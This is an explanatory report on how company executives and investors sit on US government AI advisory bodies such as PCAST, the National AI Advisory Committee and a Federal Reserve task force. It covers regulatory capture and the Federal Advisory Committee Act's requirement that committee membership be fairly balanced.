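# Industry representation on government AI advisory bodies and its effects on policy

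## What AI advisory bodies do and why companies sit on them

An advisory body is a commission, council, committee or board that recommends policy to a government but cannot decide it. Governments set up these bodies to get knowledge their own staff lack, or to let people who disagree work out a position before the matter reaches a legislature. In artificial intelligence (AI), a few companies hold much of the relevant knowledge, and people who run, own or invest in those companies often get seats. They advise on rules, contracts and subsidies that affect their own firms.

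### Regulators, lobbies and groups of officials

A body's name does not reliably show what powers it has. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, a guide for the US Congress, note that American advisory committees are also called task forces, panels, working groups and conferences, among other names. FACA, the 1972 law that governs many of them, leaves the final decision on every recommendation to federal officials. A regulator, by contrast, can make rules, investigate companies and penalise them. The Federal Trade Commission and the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) are both called commissions, but the first is a regulator and the second, which sat from 2018 to 2021, could only make recommendations.

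Lobbyists press officials from outside government on behalf of paying clients, whereas members of an advisory body take part at the government's invitation. Members hear what colleagues and officials are thinking and help write a text that is published with public authority. A company can lobby and have a seat on an advisory body at the same time.

Officials also form groups among themselves. In October 2026 President Trump named four of them to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", whose job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. Stan (2026) reported in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no budget or statutory authority, so on paper it is as weak as any advisory council. But its leaders all work for the government, so companies have to influence them from outside. FACA does not cover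 committees whose members are all full-time or permanent part-time federal employees. It also exempts committees of the National Academy of Sciences, the CIA and the Federal Reserve, according to *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, an overview by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS).

### Four American types

Four kinds of bodies advise the federal government on AI. They differ in who picks the members and who receives the advice, and both matter to a company that wants a seat.

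| Type | Who creates it | Who picks the members | How long it lasts | Who receives the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary congressional commission | Congress | Members of Congress, for some or all seats | Until a date in the statute | Congress, usually also the President |
| Standing statutory committee | Congress | Whoever the statute names, otherwise the agency head | As long as the statute provides | Whoever the statute names |
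| Presidential council | The President | The President | Two years, unless extended | The President |
| Department's own board | The department | The department's head | Two years, unless renewed | The department |

Congress has created more than 170 temporary commissions since 1989, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026). Some had less than six months to report, and others had three years or more. NSCAI was a temporary commission, whereas the National AI Advisory Committee is a standing committee that must by statute report to the President and specified congressional committees at least once every three years.

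The best-known presidential council is the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). The order that set up its present version, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025), allows up to 24 members, makes two White House officials the chairs and lets the President choose the outside members. The White House named the first outside members, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, in *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026), fourteen months into the council's two-year term.

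A department that wants its own committee must do more to justify it at the start. According to Stuessy and Marchsteiner, it must explain to the General Services Administration, which oversees FACA, why it needs the committee, why the committee serves the public interest, and why the department itself, an existing committee or a public hearing could not do the job. The department's head then generally chooses the members.

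In the 2023 fiscal year, 1,021 committees operated under FACA. Statutes required 58 percent of them, Presidents required 3 percent, and departments had created the rest at their own discretion. The committees covered subjects ranging from grain inspection to childhood vaccines, and very few dealt with AI.

### The life of a piece of advice

The advisory process has six stages: mandate, appointments, disclosure, drafting, publication and uptake. Industry members can affect most of them, but rarely the mandate, which someone else usually writes before they join.

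An advisory body's mandate narrows the advice it can give, so the same people might write quite different reports under different mandates. The PCAST order opens by declaring "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. A council with that mandate is unlikely to recommend slowing down. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) proposes a commission with a different mandate. It would have six months to produce a first report on the federal government's role, what AI developers should answer for, what information they should share, and which international agreements are most urgent.

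The official who appoints members often also decides their legal status. Special government employees owe the government their independent judgement and must disclose their financial interests to the agency. Representative members speak for an outside group, such as an industry, and do not have to make this disclosure.

The median federal advisory committee had 16 members in 2020, and most members have other jobs, so committees rely heavily on staff to draft their text. The commission on the September 11 attacks employed 80 people full time, but some commissions have few full-time staff or none, which leaves more of the drafting to members with time to spare or employees to lend. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) limits members' control by requiring a federal officer to approve the agenda and attend every meeting.

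Publication is not guaranteed, because FACA does not require a committee to write a report, though a committee that writes one must deposit it with the Library of Congress. The final stage is uptake, the adoption of a recommendation in a law, budget, order or department policy. Usually nobody has to act on a recommendation or even reply to it, and critics complain that governments ignore most of what commissions recommend. But when a presidential committee publishes a report, the President must tell Congress what he proposes to do about it or why he will do nothing. On five occasions Congress went further and gave a commission's advice nearly the force of a decision, by putting its list of military bases to close on a fast track through Congress so that members could not easily save the base in their own district.

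### Industry members and capture

An industry member is someone who works for, owns or invests in a company that the body's advice could affect. A professor who co-founded an AI company is therefore an industry member, even if the official list gives only the university. Such ties are not always disclosed. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes a proposal on AI policy by seventeen authors, five of whom had commercial affiliations that the proposal did not disclose. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded companies such as Databricks and World Labs.

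A professor who once received a company grant does not count as an industry member under this definition. According to the same work, a large majority of computer science faculty have taken money from large technology companies or worked for them. Counting industry members therefore tends to understate a panel's links to industry.

Capture is policy that serves a regulated industry at the public's expense because of that industry's influence. The idea goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries generally obtain regulation for themselves and shape it for their own benefit. As Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) explain in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, capture requires both an outcome that goes against the public interest and industry influence that produced it. If a company's engineer persuades a panel to drop a safety test that does not work, that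 is influence but not capture, because the public is better off. A bad rule that officials write without any help from companies is not capture either. And if a panel concludes after fair study that the country needs more electricity for data centres, the fact that companies welcome the conclusion does not make it wrong or show that they influenced it.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) define corporate capture more broadly in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, as a process by which public bodies come to act for corporations instead of people, and they sort it into 27 patterns. A broad definition helps to spot warning signs, but it also makes it easier to allege capture before anyone has shown a harmful result. Wei and colleagues caution against making that allegation while a debate over regulation is still open.

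Even the narrow definition is open to dispute, because people disagree about what the public interest is. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should aim for, they got 14 different goals. People also disagree about whether capture would make rules stricter or weaker. In Stigler's classic account, established firms want strict rules that keep rivals out. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies that worry to AI and concludes that legislatures should mostly leave the technology to general law. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared instead that capture would lead to rules that are too weak, or to none. Companies could use a seat on an advisory body for either aim, so the strictness of a recommendation is not enough to show whether it reflects capture.

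### Should companies have seats?

The first argument for including industry members is that they have knowledge outsiders lack. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, can study a model before anyone outside sees it. Their staff know what training costs, how much a safety measure slows a product, and which proposed rules require something engineers cannot yet build. Without them, a panel may recommend a test that does not exist or overlook a danger that has already appeared in a company's laboratory. Wei and colleagues are wary of industry influence but still regard some participation as inevitable and desirable, because it gives regulators expertise and insight into the technology.

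The government could call industry experts as witnesses instead of appointing them, but a witness answers the questions a panel already knows to ask. A member follows the whole discussion and can object when a later draft defines a term in a way that covers the wrong systems. Over several months, the other members also learn how far to trust that member's advice.

Giving companies a seat may also improve compliance. They must carry out much of what a government decides, and a firm that has helped shape a rule has less reason to fight it in court or obey it only on paper. This matters most where the government has few inspectors. Baird also argues for including AI developers because they are warning that their products could cause a catastrophe and are asking for regulation, which industries do not normally do. Baird would seat them beside congressional leaders, former officials, public interest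 representatives and independent experts.

The first objection to industry members is that they may be able to influence a panel without winning a vote, by steering it towards one problem and away from another. Another is that the expertise that justifies their seats also makes them hard to contradict. One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to fight over technical details, and compared arguing with them to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

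A company's knowledge does not necessarily reach the panel. Executives have duties to their employers, and the more valuable a piece of information about an unreleased model is, the stronger their reason to withhold it. Wei and colleagues heard repeatedly that AI companies hold back important information about their systems while advertising favourable examples. The argument for including company members because of their knowledge is sound only to the extent that they share what they know, including what embarrasses their firms.

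The most obvious objection is private gain, which also weakens the argument from compliance. The same former staffer suggested that large companies may want the law to copy their existing practice, because this costs them nothing and forces competitors to catch up. Firms may therefore comply willingly with a rule they helped to write because it requires little of them.

Finally, a panel of experts can still hear a narrow range of views. Executives and investors from the same industry tend to share assumptions about growth, competition and risk, and people whom a policy would harm may have no seat. Rivalry between firms only partly helps, because a chip maker and a model developer will correct each other where their interests differ, but not on a subsidy that both would like. The effect on the panel's advice therefore depends largely on how many seats companies hold, who fills the others,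 and whether industry members vote on and draft the advice or only provide information.

### Four questions about cause

Political influence is hard to measure, and much of it leaves no public record. When a government follows the advice of a panel on which companies hold seats, four questions help to assess whether those members brought about the policy.

1. Was the idea already on the agenda? If legislators or other experts were pressing for it before the panel met, the members may have added weight or speed, but they did not originate it.
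2. Do members' firms gain more than others? The comparison should include their competitors as well as the public. A gain shows a motive, which is some way short of showing a cause.
3. Did the government adopt the idea in recognisable form? An unusual definition or an exact figure that reappears in a statute is much better evidence than a shared theme.
4. Would a disinterested panel have said the same? If so, the industry members made no difference to the advice, even if their firms profit from it.

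Official documents don't always show where a policy idea came from. Baird, who used to run the Markle Foundation, recalls that it convened a private task force on national security in 2002, which urged intelligence agencies to move from a "need to know" to a "need to share" approach. By Baird's account, agencies began to act on this, the September 11 commission included it in its findings, and it became law. Baird is not a neutral judge of the foundation's importance, but if this account is right, anyone who read only the commission's report and the statute would credit the wrong body.

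The question about a disinterested panel is the hardest to answer because such a panel seldom exists. The nearest substitutes are the advice of a similar body without industry members, a written dissent, or proposals from the government's own analysts. The test also misses proposals that members kept out of the report, since these leave no text to trace into law. Only early drafts or the recollections of those present can reveal them.

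An invented example shows how the questions work together. A twelve-member commission, with five members from AI and cloud companies, recommends spending $1 billion a year on computing time for university researchers and requiring universities to buy it from providers with a particular security certificate. Congress enacts both parts almost word for word. Universities had been asking for the money for three years, and a panel of academics and retired judges would probably have supported it, so the industry members deserve little of the credit or blame for the spending, however much cloud companies earn from it. The certificate requirement is more likely to reflect their influence. Nobody had proposed it before, only three providers hold the certificate, and two of those employ members of the commission. A disinterested panel would probably have wanted strict security too, but would have accepted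 any equivalent certificate.

The evidence thus suggests that the certificate clause came from the industry members. The clause is capture only if it harms the public, as it does if other providers offer equally secure computing for a third less. If no other provider could meet the standard, the members influenced the law without harming the public.

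## Who has held the seats on American AI councils

Applying the four questions about cause to a real panel requires knowing who sat on it. Four civilian bodies have been prominent in advising the US government on AI: the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), the National AI Advisory Committee, the Department of Homeland Security's AI Safety and Security Board, and a Federal Reserve task force. People from companies held less than a third of the seats on President Biden's PCAST and hold every seat on the Federal Reserve task force.

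Appointment rules explain part of this range. Presidents can choose PCAST's outside members almost at will, and its make-up has varied widely from one president to the next. The statute behind the National AI Advisory Committee lists the kinds of organisation its members should come from, which gives the Secretary of Commerce less choice. The counts below use each member's main employer at the time, so a professor who also owns a company appears as an academic.

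| Body | Who picked the members | From companies | Missing groups | Main output on AI | What the government adopted | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCAST, first Trump term | President | 6 of 13, or 7 of the 15 who served | Unions, civil society | 2020 report on AI, quantum computing and other new industries | None of the research institutes it proposed opened before Trump left office | Ended |
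| PCAST, Biden | President | At most 9 of 28 | Unions | 2024 report on AI in scientific research | It backed a computing pilot that had already begun | Ended |
| PCAST, second Trump term | President | 12 of 13 | Biologists, unions, civil society | Report on AI risk, requested in October 2026 | Nothing yet | Active |
| National AI Advisory Committee | Secretary of Commerce | 12 of 27, plus the head of a trade association | State and local government | First-year report, 2023 | Some proposals matched plans already under way | Still in statute; first members' terms ran to 2025 |
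| AI Safety and Security Board | Secretary of Homeland Security | 13 of 22 | Unions, social media companies | Voluntary framework for critical infrastructure, 2024 | No binding rule | Memberships ended January 2025 |
| Federal Reserve task force | Federal Reserve | 3 of 3 | Workers, anyone without ties to AI | Report due by the end of 2026 | Nothing yet | At work |

### Two bodies from the Biden years

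Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, named the first 27 members of the National AI Advisory Committee in April 2022. The law that created the committee calls for members from universities, companies in different sectors, civil society groups and federal laboratories, and Raimondo's list followed that pattern. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, IBM and Anthropic each had someone on the committee, but so did the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. Most of the company members ran research, policy or ethics teams. The chair came from a non-profit organisation and the vice chair from Google.

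Companies were thus the largest group on the committee but not a majority. The committee's influence on later government action is hard to find. In 2020 Congress ordered a plan for a large national computing resource for AI researchers, and a separate task force delivered it before the committee's first-year report called for such a resource. A pilot opened in January 2024. Because the idea was already on the agenda, the first question about cause rules out the proposal as evidence of the committee's influence.

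The members of the Homeland Security board were far more senior. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told the department to set up the board, and in April 2024 Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas named 22 people to it. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia, and of Delta Air Lines and Occidental Petroleum, which operate the kind of infrastructure the board was meant to help protect. The governor of Maryland, the mayor of Seattle, civil rights leaders and researchers held other seats. Mayorkas deliberately left out social media companies, so Meta had no seat.

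In November 2024 the department published a voluntary framework, developed with the board, that suggested what cloud providers, AI developers and infrastructure operators should each do to keep AI safe. Voluntary guidance from a board with 13 company members seems to support the fear of weak rules that Wei and colleagues reported, but an advisory board without company members might well have written voluntary guidance too. There was little time to judge the framework's effects before January 2025, when the new administration ended the memberships of all the department's advisory committees.

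### PCAST's turn to chief executives

PCAST has the widest remit of the four. *Billionaires, chip makers and one physicist* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes it as the only body of outside advisers charged with making recommendations to the President on science, technology and innovation policy. It has covered subjects from nutrition science to the scientific workforce, and it also reviews research programmes that several agencies share. Subcommittees do most of the work. Staff from the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research centre in Washington, largely prepare the reports, according to *Trump's new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires*, a *Nature* article reprinted in *Scientific American*. Members therefore have more say over a report's subject and conclusions than over its first draft.

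On March 25, 2026, President Trump named 13 members to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). One was a university researcher, the physicist John Martinis of the University of California, Santa Barbara. Biden's council had 28 members excluding its chairs, by Scientific American's count, with 19 from academia and nine from industry and government. PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2024), the minutes of an April meeting, also lists 28 members but includes three co-chairs. The counts may differ because people joined and left over the years. Even if the three additional non-chair members in Scientific American's count were all academics, academics would still have held 16 of the other 25 seats.

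There are also two published counts for Trump's first council. Scientific American lists 13 members, excluding the chair, with seven academic scientists and six people from industry. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026), an article for the American Institute of Physics, includes all 15 people who served and counts eight university scientists. Academics made up 54 percent of the council by the first count and 53 percent by the second, compared with 8 percent in 2026. Trump may still appoint up to 11 more members, but even if all of them were academics, the share would reach only 50 percent, slightly lower than on his first council.

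The company members are also more often chief executives now. Seven of the 15 people on the first Trump council came from industry, and Taylor found that only two of them were chief executives. The other five were heads of research or chief technology officers, and the councils of Presidents Clinton, Bush, Obama and Biden had a similar mix. At least seven of the 13 people named in 2026 were chief executives at the time, and several others had been before. For example, Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, sat on Biden's council, while its chief executive, Jensen Huang, sits on Trump's current one.

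This weakens the argument that companies should have seats because of their expertise. A head of research is closer to the experiments and usually has less money at stake in any one policy. Chief executives can commit their companies to action, which chief scientists generally cannot, and they know what a rule would cost. But they seldom need a council seat to be heard. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, for example, talked with Trump at a White House dinner for technology leaders six months before the appointments. Some of the new members do have technical training, including Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD and the heads of two nuclear energy companies, who all have doctorates in engineering or physics from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

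The Biden administration gave AI company chiefs a formal advisory role before the Trump administration did. Huang and Su both sat on Biden's Homeland Security board. That board also included elected officials and civil rights leaders, who are absent from the new PCAST.

### What the members own

Most of the 13 have a direct stake in AI. Zuckerberg runs Meta and Sergey Brin co-founded Google, and both companies build frontier models. Huang's and Su's companies sell the chips that train and run such models, and Michael Dell's company sells the servers that hold the chips. Larry Ellison and Safra Catz are the executive chairman and vice chair of Oracle, which rents out computing power. Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI companies. Jacob DeWitte and Bob Mumgaard run nuclear fission and fusion companies that hope to supply data centres with electricity.

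These ten members compete on some matters, but all have reason to welcome policies that speed up data centre construction. Scientific American counted at least nine billionaires on the council and put the combined wealth of its corporate chiefs above $900 billion. A small change in a company's share price can be worth more to such people than any fee or salary.

The two remaining company members have less obvious ties to AI. David Friedberg used to run an agricultural technology company, and Fred Ehrsam co-founded the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and leads a neurotechnology start-up. Martinis, the council's only academic, co-founded the quantum computing company Qolab, so he also has a business interest when the council advises on that field, which is one of the administration's top research priorities.

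Earlier councils would also look less academic if members were classified by the company shares they held as well as by their employers. Frances Arnold, the Caltech chemist who co-chaired Biden's council, has founded several companies. But most professors on those councils had no holdings that advice on AI could greatly affect.

### Critics and the President's priorities

The council's critics have objected to the people on it and the fields it lacks. Vaughan Cooper, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Pittsburgh, wrote, "Not a single biologist and only one university researcher on PCAST." Cooper thinks this leaves the country badly prepared for competition in biotechnology. Laura Greene, a physicist who had served on Biden's council, was more positive about individual members and called Martinis and Su outstanding. A month before the appointments, the Office of Representative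 Foushee (2026) published a letter requesting more transparency about PCAST.

The choice of David Sacks, a venture capitalist, as co-chair also drew criticism. He shares the role with Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, accuses Sacks of steering Trump's AI policy to benefit industry. It cites his extensive investments in AI and cryptocurrency, for which he received ethics waivers. The investments show a motive, but they don't show that policy would otherwise have been different.

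The administration said from the start that it wanted a different kind of council. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025) complained that ideology was putting group identity above merit in science, and promised to bring together "the brightest minds from academia, industry, and government". The order, as quoted in AERA's *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2026), says that members shall have "diverse perspectives and expertise", but whether the 13 members meet the legal requirement for balance is a separate question. They are an odd group for the topic the White House announced for them, the effect of new technologies on the American workforce, because none of them represents workers.

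Kenny Evans, a science policy specialist at Rice University, told *Nature* that PCAST's membership has historically reflected the president's priorities, and that this group was "about what you would expect from the Trump administration". AI and quantum computing are first and second on the administration's list of research priorities, and it wants to quadruple commercial nuclear power by 2050. With these priorities, it would naturally appoint people from fewer fields than Biden's White House, which had advertised its council's expertise in subjects from astrophysics and agriculture to immunology and social science.

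Evans's explanation accounts for the members' fields better than for their job titles. A president whose first priority is AI could appoint AI researchers instead of chief executives, and companies employ many of the best researchers. Biden's council included Eric Horvitz, the chief scientific officer of Microsoft, and Trump's first council included Dario Gil, then the head of research at IBM.

The explanation also does not rule out industry influence, because it takes the President's priorities as given. If technology executives helped form those priorities before the council existed, the appointments are a result of influence they already had. The President may also have interests of his own. A company that Trump partly owns announced a merger with a nuclear fusion firm three months before he put a fusion executive on the council. But if Trump already held these priorities for other reasons,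 different members might have changed his policy very little, and it would be wrong to blame the council for policies he had chosen before it met.

### The request for a report on AI risk

The council received its most important known assignment on AI in October 2026. The Super Intelligence Force, the group of officials that Trump had just created, agreed at its first official meeting to commission a PCAST report on AI risk, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission head the force, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*. It asked PCAST to cover three areas:

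- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, meaning those that can serve both peaceful and harmful ends
- the control of AI models and who is accountable for them

The 13 members named in March are poorly matched to parts of this list. None is a biologist, although biosecurity makes up a third of the assignment. Biden's council would have been better equipped, since it had several life scientists and Phil Venables, who ran security at Google's cloud business. Zuckerberg and Brin have access to a great deal of knowledge about controlling models, but Meta and Google are among the companies that the report might recommend holding to account. Staff and outside experts can fill gaps in the members' knowledge more easily than they can remove a member's interest in the conclusion.

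Shortly before the request, Sacks had also suggested publicly that fears of AI harming people were overblown. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in a September interview, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). A co-chair is entitled to an opinion, and other members may disagree with it. But if the report plays down the risks, readers won't be able to tell from the text alone whether the council based that conclusion on the evidence or on its co-chair's existing view.

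The task force has 120 days from October 15, until February 12, 2027, to complete its work. As of early December 2026, PCAST does not appear to have published a report, and the White House does not appear to have announced who is drafting it. If the council follows its usual practice, staff of the Science and Technology Policy Institute will write much of the text. The task force has said it will engage with frontier developers, so companies without a seat on PCAST, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, may be able to give officials their views directly.

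The membership seems to have stayed the same since March. The White House promised further appointments "in the near future", but none appear to have been announced by early December. According to Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*, Sacks kept his post as the President's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency when he became co-chair. In September, CBS News still described him as a top Trump adviser on AI, and he does not appear to have left the council.

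Huang's position is less clear. He resigned as chief executive of Nvidia in November 2026 and returned on November 23. CBS News' *Jensen Huang said he wasn't sure if he still has security clearance* (2026) reported on December 4 that his security clearance had ended with his resignation and that the government had not restored it. A PCAST seat belongs to the person, not the company, so leaving Nvidia would not by itself have ended his membership, and no one has announced that it did. Without a clearance, however, Huang could not read any classified evidence on cyberattacks or biological weapons that the council uses for its report.

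### The Federal Reserve's task force

The smallest of the four bodies, the Federal Reserve's task force on productivity and jobs, has the highest share of industry members. It is one of five task forces that the Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, announced in June 2026 to review how the bank makes monetary policy. Its job is to assess the economic effects of AI and other new technologies. Its three leaders, whom the Fed named in July, are Marc Andreessen, who is also on PCAST; Asha Sharma, an executive vice president at Microsoft who runs its Xbox business; and Charles Jones, a Stanford economist on leave at Anthropic.

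Eight of the 12 leaders of the bank's other four task forces are professors, judging by the posts that the Federal Reserve (2026) listed, and most of the rest have worked at central banks. Three professors lead the review of the bank's own bond holdings, in which commercial banks and investors have an obvious interest. For the AI task force, by contrast, Warsh chose executives from firms developing the technology, according to Rugaber (2026) in *Andreessen, Chetty among leaders of Fed's new task forces evaluating operations*. He was free to do so because FACA exempts the bank's committees.

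In August, six Democratic senators objected to the task force's membership. *Letter to Chair Warsh on the Task Force on Productivity and Jobs* (Office of Senator Warnock, 2026) noted that all three leaders had direct financial ties to the AI industry and that nobody represented workers. Congress has told the Federal Reserve to promote maximum employment as well as stable prices, and the senators argued that workers can describe firsthand how AI is changing their jobs. They asked Warsh to add people who represent workers and have no financial ties to AI before the task force makes recommendations, but did not ask him to remove anyone.

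Warsh had answered this criticism in several ways over the summer. He told reporters that he looked for the best experts in the world and wanted people who might disagree with each other, so that every task force could have its own "family fight". When Senator Raphael Warnock asked at a hearing for someone with another viewpoint, Warsh replied that one of the leaders was an academic, meaning Jones. He told Senator Tina Smith that the bank would still make the decisions. "We haven’t outsourced this decision to three people," Warsh said, as quoted by Bracken (2026) in *Democrats stump for labor representation on Fed’s AI task force*.

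The last answer applies to every advisory body, so it does not help decide who should sit on one. The hope for disagreement is more reasonable. An investor, a manager and an economist may well differ on how fast AI will raise productivity, but they are less likely to differ on whether the industry's growth is good for the country, because all three have a financial tie to the industry. The senators' remedy would help with that, but workers know mainly how their own tasks are changing, and the Federal Reserve needs to know what is happening to employment and prices across the whole economy. A labour economist with no ties to either side might add more than a union official, and the Federal Reserve could easily have found one.

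Warsh's answer that Jones, an academic, would bring a different voice looked weaker by November. The task force held a conference at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco on November 16, with Warsh present. Andreessen and Raimondo spoke, while Jones sat in the audience. *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports Andreessen's explanation that Jones did not speak because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. An AI company's interests thus kept Jones from speaking at the event. He may still contribute freely to the report in private, but the public could not hear what he thought of Andreessen's argument.

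Andreessen used the occasion to preview his part of the report. He divided the economy into industries that change quickly, such as technology and media, and industries that change slowly, such as health care, education and housing. The slow ones, he said, "are not legally allowed to have rapid change", and regulation there could keep AI from destroying many jobs or raising growth much. This forecast is more modest than one might expect from an AI investor, but he presents regulation as the main obstacle, and his firm could profit if governments removed it.

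Other speakers at the conference reported gains from AI, including in health care, one of the sectors that Andreessen called resistant. Erik Wexler, who runs the large non-profit health system Providence, said that AI tools for transcribing appointments already save some physicians two to four hours of paperwork a day. Max Levchin, chief executive of the lending company Affirm, said that AI had made its engineers five times as productive. Both speakers were also executives describing their own organisations.

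Warsh has asked all five task forces for recommendations by the end of 2026 but has warned that some may be late. If the Federal Reserve later adopts Andreessen's division of the economy into fast and slow sectors, that alone will be poor evidence of his influence. Economists have drawn this distinction since the 1960s, when William Baumol argued that costs rise in services such as teaching and nursing because they are hard to do with less labour. His claim that regulation holds the slow sectors back is more distinctive. If the Federal Reserve's forecasts include that claim without evidence from its own economists, Andreessen's seat will be a plausible reason.

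## What the law on balanced membership requires

Unlike the Federal Reserve's task force, most federal advisory bodies are subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), which requires their membership to be fairly balanced. Whether a panel made up almost entirely of executives breaks that rule depends largely on the job the government gives it, and some judges think courts should not decide the question.

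### Why Congress passed FACA and which groups it covers

According to Stuessy and Marchsteiner, a House committee complained in a 1970 report that advisory committees had multiplied without any common policy on when they were worth their cost. A Senate report in 1972 warned that without public scrutiny the committees could expose officials to "subjective influence not in the public interest". A House report from the same year warned more specifically that special interest groups could use their seats to promote their private concerns. Industry influence was therefore one of the problems Congress had in mind when it passed FACA, along with waste and secrecy.

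FACA covers a group with outside members that the President or an agency sets up or "utilizes" to obtain advice. Under the current rules, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), the government "utilizes" a group only if it actually manages or controls the group. A department can therefore adopt the report of a think tank's all-industry panel word for word, and FACA's balance requirement does not apply to the panel.

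The rules also leave officials several ways to hear from companies without creating a covered committee. They can:

- ask people for individual advice at a roundtable or workshop, as long as the group does not meet regularly and make collective recommendations
- bring people together to exchange facts or information
- meet a trade association that already has a position it wants to share
- help companies write guidance for themselves

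Congress can exempt a committee by statute from all of FACA or from the balance requirement alone. The Director of National Intelligence can exempt that office's committees on national security grounds. FACA generally doesn't cover subcommittees that report only to their parent committee, so an agency could appoint a balanced committee and let a subcommittee of company members work on the subject that matters most to them. However, the subcommittee must follow the open-meeting rules if the parent committee adopts its advice without further discussion.

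In 2025, the Energy Department tried to rely on the exception for exchanging facts. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had picked five researchers, all known for doubting mainstream views on climate change, to write a report on the effects of greenhouse gases. Two advocacy groups sued. The department argued that it had assembled the researchers only to exchange facts or information, but Judge William Young of the federal court in Massachusetts found that their report amounted to advice. In January 2026, he ruled that the department had violated FACA. The ruling came too late to correct the group's membership, because the department had published the report in July 2025 and dissolved the group in September, a few weeks after the lawsuit began.

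FACA would probably also cover a panel of AI executives that wrote a joint report for a department, even if the department called the panel informal. It would not apply if the same executives each gave the secretary their own opinion over lunch.

### The two halves of the balance requirement

Under 5 U.S.C. 1004(b)(2), an advisory committee's membership must be "fairly balanced" in two respects: the viewpoints its members bring and the work the committee has to do. Congress wrote this requirement first as an instruction to itself for drafting bills that create committees. The next subsection requires the President and agency heads to follow the same guidelines "to the extent they are applicable".

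Balance in points of view means that people who see the matter differently should have seats, while balance in functions means that the members should have the knowledge the work requires. A committee can have one kind of balance without the other. Twelve biologists from a single AI developer could give competent advice on testing models for biological risks, but the government would hear only one company's view. A panel of a union official, a shopkeeper, a civil rights lawyer and a bishop would offer varied points of view but lack the expertise to test a model.

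FACA does not define fair balance, list the views that count or cap the share of seats an industry may hold. It also sets no priority between the two criteria when they conflict, as they do if the best-informed candidates all work for the same few AI companies.

A neighbouring provision of FACA requires whoever creates a committee to make sure that its advice will not be "inappropriately influenced by the appointing authority or by any special interest" and that it reflects the committee's own judgement. This covers a secretary who appoints loyalists as well as a company that seeks favourable treatment. The current rules require agency heads to develop procedures against such influence but don't specify what the procedures should be. The word "inappropriately" is also vague, because agencies appoint industry members to influence the advice and FACA has no test for when that influence becomes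 inappropriate.

### What an agency must write down

Until December 2025, a department that wanted its own committee had to write a membership balance plan. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2023), these plans had nine elements. A department had to describe how it would find candidates, which officials would judge the balance, and which categories of expertise or interests members would come from. It could also give the expected share of seats for each category. Committees that Congress or the President had ordered did not need a plan, though writing one was good practice.

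The General Services Administration's *Aligning the Federal Management Regulation (FMR) With the Administration’s Deregulatory Priorities* (2025) removed the requirement for balance plans on December 16, 2025. The agency was cutting rules on subjects from aircraft to mail. Its stated policy was to drop whatever a statute did not explicitly require, and the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) does not mention balance plans.

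When an agency justifies a new committee, it must now publish the justification and include its criteria for choosing a fairly balanced membership with the necessary expertise. The charter it files must now also give the approximate number of members, the expertise or experience they need, and their expected legal status. Under the same rules, agencies "should" consider which groups the advice could affect, include people with relevant qualifications on technical committees, and "conduct broad outreach". Under the previous rules, agencies were to use a variety of methods so that their call for nominees reached the interested groups.

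The only document required for a committee that the President creates is a charter. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) is one of these committees, so the White House does not have to publish its criteria for balancing the council's membership.

The change makes it harder to hold a department to its commitments. If a balance plan promised two seats to labour, a union could cite the plan when labour got none, but selection criteria can be as vague as "recognised leaders in artificial intelligence". Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the rules on committees also create no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. A challenger therefore has to argue that an agency violated FACA itself, and can use the rules only as evidence of what FACA means.

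### Who can sue, and what a court can check

FACA does not specify who may sue over an unbalanced committee. Challengers generally rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people harmed by a final agency action ask a court to set it aside. They must show standing, meaning a concrete injury of their own. In 1983 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, interpreted standing generously in this context. It reasoned that the balance requirement exists to give people directly affected by a committee's work some representation on it, so ignoring the requirement injures them. A union should pass this test if the committee is considering its members' jobs, but a citizen who merely dislikes the panel would not.

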